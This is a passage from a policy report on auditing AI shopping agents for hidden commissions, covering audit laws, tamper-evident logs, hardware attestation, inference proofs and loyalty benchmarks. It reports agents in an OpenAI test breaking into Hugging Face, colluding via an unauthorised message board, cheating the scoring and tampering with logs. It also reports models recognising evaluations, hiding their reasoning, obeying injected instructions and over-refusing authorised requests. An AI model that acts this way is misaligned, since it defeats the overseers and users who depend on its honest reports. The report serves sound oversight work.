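Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an employer with no covered tool from one that is ignoring the law.

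Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the city's audit market for *Auditing Work* and reached a similarly bleak conclusion. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and toolmakers, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. It had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints was the same mistake Minnesota's courts had made with guardians, and the city had even less reason to do it, because a rejected applicant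 usually doesn't know that software was involved.

A similar calculation could still help users of shopping agents. An auditor could work out how often an agent bought from a paying seller when an identical item was cheaper elsewhere. The law would then need to set a consequence for a bad result and apply to every registered provider, so that none could decide it was exempt.

### State frontier-AI laws and the AVERI proposal

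California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Both laws rely mainly on developers' own reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The law does not require them to hire an auditor. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

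New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws are about catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, so they don't cover a secret commission on a $450 purchase.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, has proposed more demanding audits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine the whole company, including its unreleased systems, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would need secure access to confidential material such as the inner workings of models, training processes and decision records, and would interview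 staff.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would require more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues accept that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

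They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. An AI company can alter its model, system prompt or tools at any time, so a finding may be out of date within days. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

The proposal's list of risks covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. An agent that overpays because it is pursuing the wrong goal would fall under unintended behaviour. A provider that deliberately tells its agent to favour partners is harder to place, because the agent is doing what the provider intended. An auditor could still catch this if the provider had publicly promised loyalty, since the proposal includes checking companies' safety and security claims. However, users would benefit from an explicit loyalty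 standard.

AVERI's funding illustrates how hard it is to find auditors with no ties to the industry. The Decoder reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million from funders including the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. Two of the paper's many contributors worked for the AI Underwriting Company. These ties are public, and the paper calls for compulsory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships.

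### Six days at OpenAI

An outside investigation of OpenAI's agents shows what investigators can do when a company gives them access after an incident. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then gave access to two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and to Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research. They published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August.

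The three worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and were able to reconstruct much of what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Any auditor who relied on logs that the agents could edit would have been vulnerable to such tampering.

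OpenAI controlled some of the investigation's limits. The dates in scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, and Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact the report. The investigators stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, which gave readers some idea of what an omission meant. An independent reviewer could add the same kind of statement to a provider's redacted account of a purchase.

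The inquiry focused on the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and six days was too short to explain the causes fully. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a complete investigation should examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

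METR also had no legal power to demand anything from OpenAI. One reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and thought legislation might have to compel it. That seems right for any inquiry whose findings could cost the company money. OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate after a public break-in, but a provider suspected of taking secret commissions might refuse.

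### How the two traditions differ

| | Accounts and audits of human fiduciaries | AI audits and certification |
|---|---|---|
| What the examiner looks at | Individual receipts and payments | Usually a whole system, a company's procedures or average results |
| When | After the event | Mostly before release or once a year, and occasionally after an incident |
| Who can demand it | The beneficiary or a court, and a regulator for lawyers | A regulator or platform, or nobody if the company volunteers |
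| Who pays | The trust, the fiduciary, the courts or the profession | Usually the company under examination |
| Who reads the result | The beneficiary and the court, or the regulator for lawyers | The company and sometimes a regulator, with a summary for the public |
| What silence implies | Courts resolve doubts against the fiduciary | Often nothing, and a certified provider may have the benefit of the doubt |

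The differences partly reflect what each kind of examiner is looking for. A beneficiary wants to recover a particular sum, while an AI regulator wants to stop a dangerous or discriminatory system from reaching millions of people and should not wait for each of them to complain. The hidden commission has features of both problems, because each loss occurs in an individual purchase but one instruction can cause thousands of such losses.

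The traditions can therefore be combined. New Jersey's auditors test a firm's general bookkeeping by tracing particular sums through its accounts. An auditor could similarly test a shopping agent by examining a sample of real purchases, then tell affected users how to make a claim. None of the AI laws discussed here currently requires that last step.

### When a certificate should help the provider

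The two traditions conflict most over the burden of proof. Under trust law, courts presume against a trustee who cannot produce records, whereas the AI AGENT Act draft presumes in favour of a certified provider. Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* notes that certification would not be an absolute safe harbour, but the provider would hold most of the evidence the FTC would need to rebut the presumption.

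A court's approval of a trustee's account, or independent directors' approval of an insider's deal in Delaware, also protects a fiduciary, but only for the particular dealings that the court or directors could review. A certificate for a shopping agent would cover purchases made after the certifier's review.

Such a certificate is evidence of how a provider generally behaves, and its value depends on the share of disloyal providers it screens out. Suppose that 10% of providers secretly favour partners and that every loyal provider passes. If half of the disloyal providers also pass, about 5% of certified providers are disloyal. If the certifier catches nine out of ten disloyal providers, the figure is about 1%. If providers only have to fill in a form, all of them pass and the certificate is no evidence of loyalty. The draft would let providers register on the basis of their own statements,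 so it matters that registration alone does not create the presumption.

The presumption makes most sense when the FTC is deciding which providers to investigate first or whether a provider may stay on the register. A regulator with limited staff should spend less time on providers that have passed a serious audit. The presumption makes much less sense in a dispute about one purchase. Suppose a consumer organisation shows that the seller paid the provider and that an identical item was available for $425. That evidence is far more specific than a certificate issued eight months earlier, so the presumption should end and the provider should have to explain the purchase.

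Missing records should have the same effect. A certifier would normally have checked that the provider kept them, so if the provider cannot produce the log of a purchase, its system has not worked as certified. The provider should not be able to offer the certificate in place of the log.

Few providers will volunteer for a demanding audit without some reward. A certificate could reduce the penalty for an honest mistake, or let a provider answer routine complaints with a short automated account. Neither benefit would prevent a user from recovering a secret commission.

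### How deep the audit must go

In an earlier example, an agent made 10 million purchases a year and passed over a cheaper identical offer in 200,000 of them, or 2%. If a certifier examined 100 purchases at random, it would have a 13% chance of missing all the bad ones. With 300 purchases, the chance would fall to about 0.2%. At ten minutes each, examining 300 purchases would take only 50 hours.

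This calculation assumes that the certifier can recognise a bad purchase. A certifier that saw only records of the agent's actions would find 300 purchases like the one at $450, all within the user's limit, and would pass the provider. A larger sample would not change that result. To recognise a bad purchase, the certifier would also need the search results, the system prompt and the contracts with sellers for every purchase in the sample.

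Random sampling also works badly when bad purchases are rare. If the agent favoured a partner only on headphones, affecting one purchase in 1,000, a random sample of 300 would miss the problem 74% of the time. The certifier should therefore sample extra purchases from sellers that pay the provider. Minnesota is trying something similar. The National Center for State Courts used the state's audit data to develop ten warning signs that predict the most serious findings, and Boyko told the Senate committee that the courts were about to test them.

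The certifier should itself choose which real purchases to examine, without warning the provider. A provider could make its agent behave better in tests than with customers, just as Volkswagen built diesel cars that reduced their emissions only when they detected a test. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this "Volkswagen problem" for AI in a Lawfare podcast. Real purchases are harder to fake, especially if the certifier can compare the provider's records with those of sellers and banks.

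Even with full access, auditors would find it difficult to determine why an agent acted as it did. Ellen Goodman, a law professor writing in Tech Policy Press, doubts that anyone can yet produce reliable records of an agent's reasons. She adds that an agent's honest mistake about what a user wants may be hard to distinguish from favouritism. Certifiers should therefore be careful about certifying an agent's motives. They can more safely certify that the provider discloses its payments from sellers and keeps records of the offers its agent saw, and that the agent rarely buys the more expensive of two identical items.

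The draft requires certification bodies to check agents periodically, so a provider could pass an audit and add a line about partners to the system prompt the next day. The certificate should lapse, at least for the affected purchases, when the provider makes a new deal with a seller or changes how the agent ranks offers, unless the certifier has reviewed the change. A presumption in the provider's favour seems to need at least the access and scepticism that Brundage and colleagues propose for AVERI's level 2, because level 1 still depends too much on what the company chooses to provide.

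### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The draft's independence rule for certification bodies would catch a provider that set up its own certifier, but not a certifier with 20 clients that each supplied 5% of its income. No single client would control that certifier, but any of them could move to a more lenient competitor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment that tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to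 report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited also cut their pollution.

A pollution reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI agent's loyalty, and auditors in Gujarat may have been unusually compliant before the experiment. Still, the FTC could copy most of the design. It could charge every registered provider a fee, assign certifiers at random and have a second certifier re-examine some of the purchases. Providers would still pay, but they could not choose a certifier for its leniency.

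Brundage and colleagues recommend related safeguards, including standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies and can punish them for poor work. The threat of losing its accreditation would give a certifier a reason to refuse a certificate to a large client. That threat would be more effective if the certifier also had to repay part of its fees when it missed a standing instruction in a system prompt it was supposed to read.

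## Technical evidence: what ran, what was recorded and why the agent chose

An auditor who reads a provider's system prompt still has to establish that the agent used it. A court hearing a claim over the $450 purchase would have the same problem, because most of the evidence is text on the provider's computers, where the provider could edit it. The court would want to know whether the log is complete and unaltered, and whether the stated model and instructions ran. It might also need to know why the agent chose the more expensive seller, and whether it would have chosen the cheaper one without the commission.

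Ordinary cryptography can show cheaply that nobody has changed a log. No method can yet show reliably why a model made a particular choice.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. In a hash chain, each log entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an early entry changes every later fingerprint.

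In a simplified example, a log contains only prices. Each new fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the price and keeping the last three digits. The starting fingerprint is zero.

| What the log contains | Fingerprints |
|---|---|
| A $425 offer, a $450 offer and a $450 payment | 425, 625, 825 |
| The same log after the provider changes $425 to $455 | 455, 555, 655 |
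| A $450 offer and a $450 payment, with the $425 offer never recorded | 450, 400 |

If someone outside the company wrote down 825 on the day of the purchase, the provider cannot later pretend that the rejected offer was $455. It is easy to find two texts with the same fingerprint under the toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to do this under SHA-256, the function that most real systems use.

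Someone other than the provider has to hold the final fingerprint, because a provider that controls the whole log can rewrite it from the first entry and recompute the fingerprints. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that only an outside copy would reveal such a rewrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log that stays under the operator's control.

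A Merkle tree lets a provider prove that one entry belongs to a log without showing the others. With eight entries, the provider combines their fingerprints in pairs to make four, then two, then a single root, which it publishes. To prove that a purchase was among the eight, it shows that entry and three other fingerprints, from which anyone can recompute the root. A proof for a log of a million entries needs only 20 fingerprints. Certificate Transparency, the public record that helps browsers detect wrongly issued website certificates, uses Merkle trees. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took only three kilobytes.

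Keeping these records should add little delay. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system designed to add less than a millisecond per event. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds a timestamp from an outside service and seals the whole session so that an investigator can replay it. The system in *aiAuthZ* can erase an entry's contents but keep its fingerprint, so a user could remove the purchase of a birthday present from their history without breaking the chain of records. However, the erased details would no longer help to prove a hidden commission.

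### Records the provider does not write

A hash chain cannot reveal an offer that nobody recorded. If the provider in the toy example left out the $425 offer from the start, it would deposit the fingerprint 400, and the log would pass every later check. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) separates the question of whether a log is complete from whether anyone has altered it. To check completeness, it recommends comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent does not write and that no relevant action can bypass.

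In Zhao's main example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The mail gateway records the delivery of one such email, and the agent's log contains a confirmation click, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for that email, so the claim is false. For another email, the firm has lost the server's records for the hour in question, so Zhao would call the question undecidable and name the missing record. A court has to decide anyway, and under trust law it would resolve the doubt against the firm.

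Banks and merchants could supply the outside record for a purchase. The merchant would use a secret key to sign a receipt stating the item, price, time and any payment to the agent's provider. The provider would add its own signature, and each would keep a copy and send one to the user. Neither could then change the receipt alone or deny having signed it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, already has merchants sign the contents and price of a shopping cart.

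A receipt mostly proves the $450 payment that the user already knows about. The partner seller has a reason to leave the commission out, and two valid signatures would not reveal that it was missing. The shop that lost the sale could provide better evidence by signing every price it quotes to an agent. A signed $425 quote that was missing from the provider's log would show that the log was incomplete. If the agent's search tool never contacted that shop, there would be no quote, and only an independent price record could show that the offer existed.

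### Attestation by secure hardware

A log can also be complete but describe the wrong model. Some processors can run software in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to read or change. When the software starts, the chip computes the software's fingerprint and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, a process called attestation. An auditor can compare the signed fingerprint with that of the version they approved.

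For the $450 purchase, the fingerprint would have to cover the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt and the search tool's ranking rules. If it covered only the program that loads them, the provider could add a line about partner sellers to the system prompt without changing the fingerprint.

Attestation has low enough overhead for everyday use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip in which protected operation cut output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses attestation to stop iPhones from sending data to servers running unapproved software.

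Hardware attestation is vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract the secret keys that sign attestations. With those keys they could make unprotected software look protected, and they also defeated the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD generally exclude physical attacks of this kind from the threats their technology is meant to stop.

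That exclusion is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers, but here the computer's owner may be the suspect. Attestation is much more convincing when an independent cloud company hosts the agent and the provider cannot touch the machines. Even then, a court would rely on the chip manufacturer and the cloud company.

### Proofs of a model's computation

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of model weights. It then turns the calculation behind a reply into a huge set of equations and produces a proof that they all hold. A verifier checks the equations at random points, which is overwhelmingly likely to expose any false step. The verifier can do this without having the weights or repeating the calculation. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing about the weights.

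Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply (a token is a word or part of a word) from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system that proves which model produced a reply. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts its cost at 70 to 95 times that of running the model normally. FlashProve works on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as ordinary computation and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

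By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, and the system does not check the random sampling usually used to pick each word. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling, but its proofs exceed 100 megabytes. They are also not zero-knowledge, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

Both also apply their proofs to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and their results can vary slightly with the order in which a chip adds those decimals. A small difference can change one word and then everything after it. Sable's whole-number model and the original agreed on the most likely next token in 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers. Otherwise, the proof would cover a different program from the one that bought the item.

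Session length is another obstacle. The four-megabyte shopping session in the earlier storage example contains roughly a million tokens, while Sable's longest tested sequence has 16,384. Even if the cost rose only in proportion to length, proving that session would cost about $16. That is too much to spend on every $450 purchase, but a provider could prove only the step in which the agent chose the seller.

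Song's system works with the model as customers use it, covers hidden prompts and hidden reasoning, and checks a random sample of the calculation. On a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, producing a proof still took about 103 times as long as producing the reply, so Song suggests proving only 1% of replies.

At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model, a swap that changes nearly the whole calculation. The settings are far too loose for a shopping agent, because replacing one seller's name with another may change only a few tokens.

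None of this would prove that the $425 offer reached the agent, because Song does not try to verify what outside tools return. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) extends proofs to an agent's whole transcript, including the tools that the provider runs, so that the provider cannot invent their results. A search tool that correctly follows a biased ranking rule would still pass. In a loyalty case, these proofs would mainly serve to show that the prompt an auditor read is the one that ran, and someone would still have to read it and notice the line about partners.

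### Tests for swapped models

Outsiders can sometimes test a service without the provider's help by sending the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checking whether the replies differ more than chance would explain. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2025) and found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models produced replies that differed statistically from those of the originals.

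The difference does not prove fraud, because a service may have compressed the model or changed its settings. According to Song, these tests also fail to detect substitution when a provider uses another model for 20% or fewer of its replies.

An auditor with the weights can do much better. Models use random numbers to choose words, so an auditor who also knows those numbers can predict almost exactly what the real model should have produced. Song reports that the method in *DiFR* distinguished a compressed model from the original almost perfectly. But the auditor also needs the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, which the user of a shopping agent does not have.

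These tests compare a service with a known original. A shopping agent's private system prompt has no public original, so a user cannot run the same comparison to look for a line about partners.

### Hidden token charges

Many providers charge by the token, including for reasoning the user never sees. A user might be billed for 20,000 hidden tokens with no way to count them, much like a client billed for hours of a lawyer's unseen research. A high bill is weak evidence of overcharging, because token use can vary widely even when the model and task are the same. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites research in which a model used up to 30 times as many tokens on one attempt at a coding task as on another.

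A provider that charges per token can overstate the count even when the user sees the text, because the same word can be split into one token or several. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), by Ander Artola Velasco, Stratis Tsirtsis and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez, describes an auditor that sends a series of requests and adds up the evidence that the reported counts are too high. In experiments, the auditor identified dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 replies, with less than a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest one.

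Auditing hidden reasoning requires the provider's cooperation. In *CoIn* (2025), by Guoheng Sun and colleagues, the provider puts fingerprints of its hidden tokens into a hash tree. A trusted auditor then checks the count and samples parts of the reasoning to see whether they relate to the answer. The method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. It would have much more trouble catching a provider that made its model reason at needless length, because those tokens would be real and relevant.

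### Running the purchase again

Even perfect records of the $450 purchase would not show what the agent would have done without the commission. An expert can test this with a counterfactual re-run, which gives the same agent the same task and offers, with and without whatever the commission changed, such as the line about partner sellers. The expert runs each version many times because the agent does not always make the same choice.

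Suppose the agent picks the $450 offer in 80 of 100 runs with the line and in 30 of 100 without it. The share of the more expensive choices that is due to the line is

(0.8 − 0.3)/0.8 = 62.5%.

About 30 of the 80 purchases would have happened anyway, and the line caused the other 50, or 62.5%. The user would therefore have shown that the line more likely than not caused the overpayment. If the court instead awarded damages in proportion to that probability, the user would get 62.5% of the $25, or about $15.63.

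This calculation assumes that the line never drives the agent away from the partner. It might do so if the model sometimes treated the instruction as suspicious, and the line could then have caused more than 50 of the 80 purchases. Only 20 runs with the line ended in the cheaper choice, so at most 20 of the 30 expensive choices made without it could have switched to the cheaper one. At least ten would have been expensive either way. The line therefore caused between 50 and 70 of the 80 purchases, or 62.5% to 87.5%.

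The 62.5% figure is also subject to chance. With 100 runs of each kind, its 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 73%, which extends just below 50%. With 400 runs of each kind and the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 56% and 68%. If each run cost 50 cents, the 800 runs would cost $400, which is far too much to spend on one user but very reasonable for 10,000 users who received the same instruction.

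The expert must also remove everything the commission changed. For example, Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, ran two AI models through the same negotiations twice, once normally and once with an added sentence that told the other side the user's limit. That sentence lowered the models' scores by 0.30 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is a deal at the user's limit and 1 is the best available deal. Those figures cover only pairs in which both runs ended in a deal and the model had not already revealed the limit in the normal run. Across all pairs, the apparent drop was only 0.21 and 0.12, largely because the models had already revealed the limit in up to 42% of the normal runs.

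If the expert re-ran the purchase but left a biased search tool in place, as in the earlier hotel example, the re-run would understate the commission's effect in the same way.

### Retired models, changed websites and trained preferences

A re-run needs the original model. If the provider has deleted it, a newer version is a poor substitute, since the models in the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues recommended the sponsored flight at very different rates. Storing old weights is feasible. In November 2025 Anthropic promised, mainly for reasons unrelated to litigation, to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists.

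Websites change much faster than models. By the time of the lawsuit, the $425 offer will probably have disappeared, so the expert has to use saved pages. A sealed session of the kind described in *NovaFabric* would help, but it contains only the pages the agent opened. If the expert reruns the agent without the line about partners, it might try to open the cheaper seller's page, which nobody saved. The provider would therefore need to save the full search results and the details of every offer, including those the agent ignored.

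A preference trained into the model is harder to remove. Suppose the provider trained its model on thousands of examples in which a good assistant chose the partner. The agent might then pick the $450 offer in 80 of 100 runs whether or not the system prompt mentioned partners. The formula would give zero, but that would show only that the prompt's line about partners made no difference.

The expert could instead swap the sellers' names and keep the prices and delivery terms the same. If the agent's choices followed the partner's name, the model would have a preference for that seller. The swap could not show that the provider created the preference on purpose, because it could also have come from ordinary web text praising the seller. The expert would need the training data, or an earlier version of the model for comparison, to determine which explanation was right.

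As a check on the re-run, the runs with the line in place should choose the partner about as often as the agent did for real users facing similar offers. If the agent chose the partner for 80% of real users but only 50% of the time in the re-run, something is different, and the court should not rely on the result. Attestation or a proof of computation would help rule out a substituted model.

### What written reasoning reveals

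Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A log of the $450 purchase might contain a note that the partner had "better buyer protection". A court would take a human agent's note from the same day fairly seriously, but a model's note deserves less weight.

Cheong and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and others, who gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always in the same position. This pattern influenced the models' answers, but their explanations, though plausible, never mentioned it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models by slipping hints into questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

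Both experiments used models that are now old, but the problem shows little sign of going away. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A court could still use this evidence against a provider. A statement by the agent that it should choose the partner because of the commission would be strong evidence of disloyalty, since a model is unlikely to invent that motive when nothing in its instructions suggests it. An innocent explanation, or no mention of the commission, would do little to clear the provider.

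Researchers are also trying to work out a model's reasons from its internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each word. Anthropic already uses tools in its monitoring that translate some of this activity into text. But Lindsey warns in a December 2026 update that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

That is a strong reason not to decide a lawsuit on them, though an investigator could use them to choose what to examine. If a tool's output suggested that partner status was represented in the model when it chose, the expert could remove that information and run the purchase again. Anyone with the same weights and the exact text of the session can largely recompute the model's internal activity, so the provider would not need to have stored it.

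### Loyalty tests

Other researchers test whether agents generally behave as a fiduciary should. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a written contract listing its duties and tested it in 47 scenarios. GPT-4o mini passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios (82.5%) and all seven business ones, as judged by another language model. Greenwood highlights excessive caution, where the model refused requests that the user had authorised.

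The test provides very little evidence on hidden commissions. Only three scenarios involved a conflict of interest that the scoring could assess, and the model passed all three. A model that failed half of such cases would still pass all three about one time in eight. The model had also just read a contract forbidding the conduct, whereas the line about partners would instruct it to do the opposite.

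Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench is larger and tougher. Agents negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated user, and fixed rules, rather than another model, detect most breaches. An agent succeeds only if it gets the right outcome without breaking the user's limit, acting without permission or revealing confidential facts. Across 17 models with public weights, the success rate ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple program written with knowledge of how the test worked reached 92%, so the task was achievable.

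Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. The most common problem was that agents disclosed too much. In one case, an agent seeking a billing credit told the other side the lowest amount its user would accept, and the other side offered exactly that. Models also obeyed instructions hidden in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of cases.

Even so, the agent in the $450 purchase would pass the benchmark's loyalty check, which tests whether the agent accepted terms worse than the user's limit, in this case $500. The benchmark reports the quality of each deal separately, but none of its scenarios includes a commission for the agent's own provider. A certifier would need tests in which sponsored sellers compete with cheaper offers for the same product, closer to the tests Wu and colleagues used for flights.

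Any such test also has to allow for models that recognise it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a test may not behave better in it, but if it does, a loyalty score from obviously artificial scenarios could be too high even if the provider did not set out to cheat. That is another reason for auditors to sample real purchases.

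### Matching the evidence to the remedies

The remedies that depend least on the agent's reasons are the closest to being usable. A court can take away a commission using ordinary payment records, but nobody can yet supply the evidence that a rule based on the agent's true motive would require.

| Legal remedy | Technical evidence it needs | How ready that evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Account of the purchase | A log of instructions, offers and seller payments, with its fingerprint held by an outsider | Ready for detecting changes; completeness depends on records from sellers, banks or price trackers |
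| Resolving doubts against a provider with missing records | Proof that a record should exist but does not | Ready for gaps in a numbered log; harder for offers that nobody recorded |
| Profit-stripping | Payments from the seller to the provider or its affiliates | Ready for commissions on each sale; poor for yearly fees and gains from data |
| Presumption of breach | A tie between provider and seller, and a cheaper identical offer | The technology is ready, but there is no register of ties |
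| Shifting the burden on loss causation | From the user, the breach and the loss; from the provider, a counterfactual re-run | Usable if the model and all the offers survive; weak for trained preferences |
| Damages in proportion to the commission's effect | Hundreds of runs with and without the commission's influence | Affordable for large groups of users, with the same weaknesses as any re-run |
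| Presumption in favour of a certified provider | Proof that the audited model, prompt and ranking rules were the ones that ran | Attestation is usable but open to physical attack; full proofs are slow and cover short sessions |
| Liability that depends on the agent's actual motive | A reliable explanation of why the model chose | Not ready; written reasoning and internal monitoring can only support other evidence |

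## Who owes the duty, who enforces it and whether the analogy holds

Three companies may hold the evidence about the $450 purchase. The developer has the model's weights and training data, the deployer has the system prompt and the contract with the seller, and a separate tool supplier may have the search results. A law that puts duties on "the provider" has to specify which of them it means. It also needs an enforcer other than the user, because few users will sue over $25.

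### The Stanford proposal

In the Stanford issue brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose making both developers and deployers fiduciaries. They want Congress to impose the duty of loyalty by statute because they doubt that courts would do so on their own. In agency law the principal controls the agent, but a user has no such control over the company behind an AI agent.

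The duty would apply only while an agent acts on authority the user has delegated, and only within that task. This limit is modeled on ERISA, the federal pensions law, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A provider could therefore owe loyalty when its agent picks a seller but not when the provider sets its subscription price.

Developers and deployers would have to disclose referral fees and other ties that could influence the agent. They could not steer users to their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests. They would need users' informed consent to use data from a task for anything else, including advertising and model training. They would also need users' express approval before some high-stakes actions.

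The hidden $20 commission would clearly break the disclosure rule. Whether it would also break the steering rule is less certain, because the provider would argue that an overpayment of about 6% is not material. The user might also have to wait for protection, since Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with sectors such as health care and finance. Those sectors carry the worst risks, but professionals there already owe duties to patients and clients. The buyer of a $450 item has almost no such protection.

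Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect private lawsuits to be enough, even if the statute allowed them. Users cannot see that an agent has steered them, and most would lose too little to justify a claim. The brief therefore also proposes public measures. Companies would report to the FTC when an agent acted without authority, cost a user money or seriously departed from instructions. Agents would also carry credentials that let a bank or shop check who operates them and what the user has authorised.

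Incident reports should help with errors, such as an agent deleting a user's email. They seem much less useful for secret commissions, because the company that has to file the report is the one that made the deal.

The draft AI AGENT Act covers fewer companies. It defines a provider as an entity that "operates or offers" an agent, so a developer that only sells a deployer access to its model would seem to owe no duty under it. That gap would matter if the agent's preference for a partner came from training.

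### The case against calling them agents

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot fill the role of a human agent. Agency law assumes that the principal and agent deal with each other directly, but several companies shape an AI agent, and the user has no contract with most of them. Like Riedl and Desai, they also argue that liability cannot deter software.

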